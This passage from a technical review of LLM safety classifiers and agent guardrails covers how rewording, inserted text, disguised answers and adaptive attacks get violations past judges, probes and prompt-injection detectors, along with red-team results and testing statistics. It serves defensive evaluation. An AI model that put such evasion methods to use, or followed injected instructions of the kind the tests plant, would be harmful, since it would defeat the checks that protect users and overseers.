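| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with violent words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

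(The first three training sets that include harmful requests also include harmless ones, but only the last two sets reword them.)

After training on all three wordings of the harmful requests, the model caught nearly every violation, but it had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a warning sign. Rewording the harmless requests in the same way fixed most of this. The remaining errors, shown in the last column, appeared even when Karne trained on the original wording alone, because violent words occurred only in the harmful examples.

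Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is a common remedy for false alarms, but it can make a classifier miss more violations. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts to the training set with the original wordings, the share of violations caught fell to 4%. The added prompts were mostly indirect and all labeled "safe", so the model learned to associate indirect wording with that label. Any style that appears under only one label can become a shortcut for predicting it.

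In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabulary shortcut that Biswas found contributes to false alarms. When they edited a set of harmless prompts to remove words common in attacks, ProtectAI-v2's false-block rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% and Prompt Guard 2's from 11.5% to 1.7%. Three other detectors still rejected between 48% and 87% of the edited prompts, so vocabulary explains only some of the false alarms.

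How much θ has to move after training depends on the harmless examples used. In one of Karne's runs, every harmless example contained violent words. The trained model scored 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts near 1, so θ had to rise to 0.9995 to keep false blocks at 1%. At that threshold, the model caught only 40% of the violations. When the harmless examples were ordinary prompts in three wordings, the model caught 89% at the same false-block rate. An operator who kept the old θ after training would not know the rate of false blocks or missed violations.

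Training gave a better tradeoff between catching violations and blocking harmless prompts than lowering the original model's threshold did. Even with a threshold low enough to block 10% of ordinary prompts, the original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the violations, and it blocked 11.2% of the harmless prompts with violent words.

The gains carried over only partly to other attacks. On 24 outside test sets, the model trained on both kinds of request in three wordings caught 55% on average, up from 44%. On persuasive rewrites, it caught 36%, up from 8%. Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern but blocked more harmless prompts. It caught 90% of the indirect violations instead of 5%, but blocked 30% of the harmless prompts with violent words, or 13% when trained with the extra examples and penalty. Nobody searched for new rewrites against the trained models, so these figures don't set an upper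 limit on the robustness margin.

### Giving the classifier more to read

A user who wants dangerous information from a chatbot can word the request in almost any way, but has less freedom over the answer, which must contain the information to be useful. An earlier safeguard at Anthropic used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It scores the answer repeatedly as the chatbot writes it, so the guardrail can stop the chatbot partway through.

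An attacker can still ask for an answer in disguise, but this often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two disguises suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

To compare the systems, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for attacks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds for the first two systems so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if, by their scoring, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the eight questions.

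| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the earlier system. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would happen about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic, so it didn't get its result by blocking more.

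The two-stage cascade reduces computation by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Since the guardrail blocks only what both classifiers flag, an attack that gets past the first never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. Sending a harmless exchange to the second classifier uses some computation but doesn't block it. Part of the saving comes from a newer second-stage model with a faster pipeline, which cut computation by a factor of three on its own.

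The final system, the production system from the first section, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe and blends the two scores with nearly equal weights. To keep one odd token from triggering an alarm, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on an average over 16 consecutive tokens and gave more weight to the parts of an exchange that the probe rated most harmful.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. On real traffic in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. That figure is a share of all traffic, and the refusals could include real violations, so it is not exactly a false-block rate.

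These are good results for the topics tested, but a determined attacker may do better than the paid testers. The testers found no attack on the two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. The systems guarded different chatbots and used different generations of classifier, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each design change.

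Probes may do less well on requests that are worded softly. Karne trained probes on public data and tested them on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. The two main probes missed 259 and 270 of them, while the four text classifiers missed between 153 and 321. Activations showed less sign of harm as the wording got softer, so the probes tended to miss the same requests that Gemma failed to refuse. Shire and Kim also recommend rechecking a probe's error rates after each update to the guarded model. They found that updating a base model moved the threshold more than updating a model that had already gone through later training.

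Extra context helps only if the classifier can use it. In the test where Ray varied whether an instruction came from the user or from untrusted text, the 7-billion-parameter judge nearly always rated the unauthorized call as riskier. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so 56% of the time and the half-billion-parameter judge 50%, which is chance.

### When a second classifier helps

An operator can run two classifiers and block whenever either one flags an input. Suppose their miss rates are β₁ and β₂ and their false-block rates are α₁ and α₂. Ray gives limits that hold however their errors are related:

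max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) ≤ combined miss rate ≤ min(β₁, β₂)

max(α₁, α₂) ≤ combined false-block rate ≤ min(1, α₁ + α₂).

If each classifier misses 10% of violations and blocks 3% of compliant inputs, the combination misses between 0% and 10% of violations and blocks between 3% and 6% of compliant inputs. It misses no violations if the two classifiers never miss the same one, and 10% if the second catches nothing that the first missed.

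The correlation r between their misses determines where in this range the miss rate falls. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

combined miss rate = β₁β₂ + r√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂)).

With two 10% miss rates, the combination misses 1% if the errors are uncorrelated and 4.9% if r is 0.43.

The second figure is realistic for a pair of judges. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have, so the correlation between their errors was 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, about what independence predicts.

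A classifier's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a group of judges. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those actions, even though it missed 85.7% of the actions by itself.

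A second classifier also uses up some of the allowance for false blocks. Karne ran seven classifiers in pairs, with each threshold set to block 1% of ordinary prompts. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single classifier, but it blocked 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At 1.8%, the single classifier missed 116. When Karne raised the thresholds so that each pair blocked only 1% in total, the best pair missed 163, 10 more than the best single classifier.

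Averaging the two scores can work better than blocking whenever either score is high. In Karne's test, averaging beat the best single classifier for only one of 21 pairs, reducing the misses to 133. Cunningham and colleagues got better results on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, where averaging the scores of a probe and a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone at the same refusal rate. Those two scores were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. They chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

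A single real classifier usually falls short of the ROC frontier for the information it uses, and a good combination of classifiers can recover some of the difference. This is consistent with Ray's theorem that no combination can beat the frontier for the same information.

An attacker can also change the correlation. Yang's actions came from fixed test sets, but an attacker who knew the rules and the judge could look for an action that gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot model from 2023, against attackers who adapted to each safeguard. A guard classifier cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. One of those five, a probe with an AUC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts, blocked none of the attacked prompts. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got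 past the guard classifier 19% of the time.

The combination of all seven refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted from the individual results. It also let more attacks through than predicted wherever the data were good enough to tell.

### Taking the decision away from the score

The combined miss rate is at most min(β₁, β₂), and this limit also holds under attack if β₁ and β₂ are the miss rates under that attack. A check that no rewrite can evade therefore stops the violations it covers, however weak the classifier used with it.

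Yang's rules match patterns in the text of a proposed action, but the same action can be worded in many ways. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of cases from domains they did not target. A spending cap instead checks the amount and recipient that the payment software will use. Its robustness margin is zero as long as the attacker can't change those values without changing the payment.

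Ray works out which rules a guardrail can exactly enforce if it has to decide before each action and can't undo anything. Every violation of such a rule must show up at a definite step. For example, a guardrail can enforce "no payment without an earlier confirmation" by blocking the payment. It can't enforce "every payment must eventually be confirmed", because nothing has gone wrong yet when the payment is proposed, and the confirmation may never come once the payment is allowed. An operator can often solve this by requiring the confirmation first.

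A mistake in a long list of rules could leave it unable to block anything, so an operator may also want to check whether it ever can. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can do it if the rules only add to running totals and compare each total with a fixed limit, subject to some further restrictions. Spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after access is revoked" all meet these conditions.

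Exact rules are often stricter than the policy. An exact version of the email assistant's rule on personal data would block all email to anyone outside the approved list. If 30% of compliant emails go to people outside the list, the false-block rate is at least 30%. Ray notes that the software can make these blocks less disruptive by substituting a permitted action for the blocked one. For example, it could save the email as a draft for the user to send.

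Another option, used in CaMeL, is to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. The agent plans its tool calls from the user's request before it reads any outside text. That text can then supply values, such as an invoice number, but can't add a call. The software also has to track where each value came from, because an attacker could misuse a planned call by supplying the recipient's address.

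With this separation, a false claim of approval on a web page can't authorize a payment, regardless of the score a judge would have given it. But some tasks don't allow the separation. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the assistant can't plan its actions before reading the email. It must either ask the user to approve each action or let the email influence what it does, and in the second case the guardrail still needs a classifier.

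## Testing a guardrail under attack

The operator can measure how much particular rewrites raise the miss rate for decisions that still depend on a score, but a poorly designed test can fail to detect the increase or exaggerate it.

### Fixing the threshold first

The operator should choose the threshold θ before scoring any test data and keep it fixed. Choosing a new threshold for each test set after seeing the scores gives the classifier's best possible result on each set, but a deployed guardrail has to use the same θ on everything it receives. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of a prompt-injection detector, applied one threshold to all 16 of its public test sets. For comparisons with competitors, it adjusted the threshold on each set to match the competitor's published false-block rate, and it acknowledges that this slightly overstates the detector's results.

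The rule for choosing θ also matters. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same DeBERTa model five times with different random seeds and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a validation set. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, yet the F1 score on new data was always about 0.988. Because F1 barely changes over a wide range of thresholds, a target for one of the error rates is more useful for choosing θ.

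### Rewriting every violation

With θ fixed, the operator collects violations, rewrites every one according to a rule chosen in advance, and checks that the act and its label have not changed. Suppose a guardrail misses 20 of 100 violations before the rewrite and 35 afterward:

| | Caught after rewrite | Missed after rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 63 | 17 |
| Missed before | 2 | 18 |

Rewriting every violation adds 17 misses and removes 2, so the miss rate rises by 15 percentage points. An attacker who can run the classifier would not rewrite the 2 violations that it catches only after rewriting, and would raise the miss rate by 17 points. The robustness margin η assumes an attacker who picks the best version of each violation, so it is at least 0.17 on this sample.

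The operator should report new misses and new catches separately. The message that Biswas addressed to the Qwen judge increased misses by a net 21, but an attacker who used it only where it helped would have gained 31.

An attacker only needs to rewrite the violations that a judge already catches, so a test might include only those. In the example, 17 of 80 caught violations (21%) get through after the rewrite. This 21% can't be added to the original miss rate of 20%, because it is a share of the caught violations, while the miss rate is a share of all violations.

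A test on caught violations also can't show that a rewrite helps the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 missed fewer of Ray's violations after the 16-token insertion than before it, but a test without its original misses could have shown only harm or no effect. Random variation in scores also biases the test toward showing harm, because violations just above θ can fall below it, while those just below θ are not in the sample to offset them. If each judge is tested on its own caught violations, a weak judge that catches only blatant ones may get an easier test than a strong judge.

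One of Ray's side tests used 34 violations that had already been flagged and let the attacker use the best of 12 rewrites on each. The miss rate rose by 45 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 64 points for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 37 and 49 points in the main test. The side test changed both the sample and the number of rewrites, so it can't show how much each contributed to the larger increases. When content was blocked if either judge flagged a violation, the miss rate still rose by 41 points, because the same rewrite often got past both.

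### Putting an interval around the increase

Comparing each rewritten violation with its own original gives a more precise result than comparing two separate groups. With n violations, b new misses and c new catches, the increase is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ).

In the example, the standard error is 4.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of 7 to 23 points. If the operator had tested the originals of 100 violations and the rewrites of a different 100, the same miss rates would give an interval of 3 to 27 points. Pairing also removes the chance that one group is harder to detect than the other.

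The formula assumes that the violations are independent. If the 100 violations are ten variants of each of ten attacks, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 100, and the operator should compute the interval by resampling whole attacks.

A test of many judges needs wider confidence intervals than a test of one. With eleven separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one excludes the true value is 43% if the errors are independent. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all eleven contain their true values 95% of the time. The simplest method gives each judge a 99.5% interval, which is about 45% wider than a 95% interval. Using the same resampled violations for every judge can give narrower intervals, because it accounts for the correlation between the judges' errors. Ray used this method with 20,000 resamples.

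The choice of interval affects what a reader would conclude about Claude Opus 4.5. The simultaneous interval for the change in its miss rate includes zero, but by a rough calculation an ordinary 95% interval would have excluded zero, running from a fall of 26 points to a fall of 3. A reader might then have concluded that the insertion makes this judge safer, even though some of the eleven judges were likely to show a large change by chance.

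### What a clean result proves

Suppose the operator rewrites n violations and none of them flips from caught to missed. If a share p of all violations would flip, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Violations tested, with no flips | 95% upper limit on the share that would flip |
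|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

So even if a judge had shown no flips on Ray's 35 violations, the true flip rate could have been as high as 8%. With no flips on 598 violations, the upper limit is 0.5%. A single flip raises it to 0.8%, and the operator would then need about 950 violations in total, with no more flips, to get it back to 0.5%.

In the earlier example of a 20-decision episode, a margin of 0.5% would use the whole miss budget for each decision. To keep half the budget, the operator would need to test 1,197 violations and see no flips.

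These limits cover only the rewrites tried, at the threshold tested. If the operator tries five rewrites on each violation and counts a flip whenever any of them works, the limit applies to an attacker who has only those five. Testing more violations does not extend the limit to a sixth rewrite, and only a certificate covers rewrites that nobody has tried.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks chosen without reference to the guardrail, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the guardrail and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers broke 12 well-known defenses. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

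*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses. The defenses that did best against fixed attacks included PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, but adaptive attacks on these defenses succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Adaptive attacks take substantial resources to run, so the researchers used only 40 cases for each target model, all from a subset on which the model was vulnerable. The 50% figure is therefore imprecise and probably overstates how often the attacks would succeed in general.

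Results from an adaptive attack should include the attack budget. Twenty failed attempts per violation are weak evidence that a guardrail would withstand an attacker who can make 2,000, especially if the testers saw only whether the guardrail blocked and the attacker can see the score. If the operator is looking for a single rewrite that gets any violation past the guardrail, the one that does best on 50 violations will usually do somewhat worse on new ones, so the operator should measure it on a second set. If the attack instead runs a new search for each violation, no second set is needed, because a real attacker could run the same search.

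### Reading red-team results

Companies that hire people to attack a system often report how many hours the attackers spent and how many vulnerabilities they found. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which was 0.019 for Anthropic's earlier classifiers and 0.005 for the production system.

This rate doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, because testers send most of their queries while looking for an attack, and once they find one it can work repeatedly. Someone who learns the attack from its discoverer needs very few queries. The rate also falls if testers send more queries that have little chance of working, so it is hard to compare across red-teaming programs.

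The counts are small too, and the production system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. If vulnerabilities are found at random, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the earlier system's rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favorable to the production system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

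Hours can refer to total effort or to the time one successful attack took. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, but whoever found the vulnerability needed only 30. The 30-hour figure is the better guide to how long a skilled attacker might need, although it comes from a single success. On the earlier system, testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier, which guarded a different chatbot, took 100 hours.

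The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in this time for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Red-team hours are therefore best read as an estimate of the effort an attack takes, and they are poor evidence that no attack exists.

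### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector can do well on a benchmark because its training data resembled the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 prompt-injection detectors and two judges on the text that tools return to an agent. To get harmless examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labeled every output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

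The table gives results for eight of the 17 systems. The first three columns show the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-block rate. The last shows the share of attack-free AgentDojo tasks in which the detector would flag at least one harmless output at its default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
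| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | – |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |

An operator choosing a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks. Across the 15 detectors, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could easily be chance.

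Rankings by false-block rate were more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, but the rates themselves could still differ a lot. Prismor flagged 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench.

PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. The data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though none of the attacks in Liu's test. It also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so training on the attack text didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but that data did include attacks planted in documents and tool outputs.

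Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. This is plausible and fits the shortcuts that Biswas and Karne found, but Liu could check it for only two of the detectors, because the developers of the others had not published enough training data.

Detection rates also depend on the kind of attack. On BIPIA, the attacks hardest to detect were instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best system caught 39%, and every other one caught at most 20%. An operator who tests only on attacks meant to send money or steal data wouldn't notice this weakness.

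Small changes in input format can affect the result. PIGuard reads AgentDojo outputs as lists of labeled values. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-block rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. The operator should therefore test the exact text that the software passes to the classifier. Even without the labels, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false-block rate.

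These detection rates are probably too high. Liu set each threshold using the same harmless outputs used to measure the false-block rate, and none of the attacks adapted to the detectors.

### When attacks are rare

Most test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Attacks made up 53% of the main test set in PIDS-Bench. Shire and Kim calculated how their detectors' precision, the share of blocked prompts that are really attacks, would change as attacks became rarer:

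| Harmless prompts per attack | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The detectors and thresholds are the same in every row. When one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the DeBERTa detector blocks about 13 harmless prompts for each attack it catches. It would need a false-block rate of about 0.1% for half of its blocks to be correct.

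Precision would be even lower on traffic that discusses security. Shire and Kim selected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets that mention topics such as security, system prompts or instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector blocked 31% of these prompts. If such prompts made up a tenth of harmless traffic and one prompt in a thousand was an attack, precision would be about 2%.

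Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. In one training run, the detector scored about a third of the harmless prompts in a larger stress set at 0.9 or higher. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking at most 10% of the 872 prompts. The lowest blocking rate that kept F1 at that level averaged 22.6% over the five training runs.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. The false-block rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 test prompts they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public datasets. An operator who tested only on the first group would have thought the problem was solved.

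Their test of disguised attacks has the same weakness. The DeBERTa detector caught 98.7% of attacks disguised with look-alike symbols, invisible characters or numbers in place of letters. But the training data contained these kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch new ones.

### Running the agent with the guardrail on

The tests so far use a fixed list of inputs, but a guardrail also changes what an agent does next. Ray proves that classifier scores and recordings made without a guardrail can't determine how well the guardrail will work. The proof uses two hypothetical agents that behave identically until a guardrail blocks their first action. Then one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The classifier has the same error rates on both agents, and their recordings without a guardrail look the same, but the second agent needs more intervention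 to keep it safe.

To see what happens in practice, Ray ran an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B on AgentDojo tasks, with an attacker's instructions planted in the data it read. There were 949 episodes under each of three conditions:

| | No guardrail | 7B judge, θ = 0.7 | 3B judge, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
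| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most of the attacks, but it also blocked nearly four in five calls. In the 560 episodes with office tasks such as email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, yet the judge blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the other 389 episodes, attack success fell from 11.6% to 1.0%.

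Some of that reduction may have come simply from blocking so many calls. Assuming the agent doesn't retry, blocking the same share of calls at random in each group of tasks would have left about 14 successful attacks if each attack needed one call, and about 5 if each needed two. A run with random blocking would show how much the judge's scores contribute.

The result for the 7-billion-parameter judge was not statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B was one of the better judges on the fixed inputs of Ray's static test, but it did no better than the smaller judge here and was not a useful guardrail. On banking tasks, it blocked up to 35% of calls, but attacks fell only from 12 to 9, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

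Ray also reran the 389 episodes and compared each one with and without the guardrail. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the guardrail to blocking, which can lead the agent to take a different series of actions.

This explanation is reasonable, but some of these attacks may be due to random variation between runs. Without a guardrail, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed. Running the unguarded agent twice and comparing the results episode by episode would show how many differences to expect by chance.

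The planted instructions targeted the agent, not the judge. Ray's 16-token insertion had misled the 3B judge in the static test, but these runs did not test it against the running system. A full test would combine the two attacks and record how many actions the agent proposes after being blocked, since H has to include them.

### What to report

Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard that covers the policy, the target error rates, the agent's response to blocks, and the assumptions behind any guarantee. An operator who has run the tests above can report:

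- the threshold θ, the rule and data that set it, and the version of the classifier
- the miss rate and false-block rate at θ, with the number of examples behind each, and the expected precision at the rate of attacks in real traffic
- the calibration population, including its size, its source and the reasons to expect later violations to resemble it
- the permitted rewrites, including where the attacker can write, how much they can change, what they know about the classifier and how many attempts they get
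- the measured increase in the miss rate with its interval, along with the separate counts of new misses and new catches
- any proven upper limit on the robustness margin and the rewrites it covers, or a statement that no such limit exists
- the attack success rate, task completion rate and share of calls blocked when the agent runs with and without the guardrail, including any attacks that succeed only when it is on.
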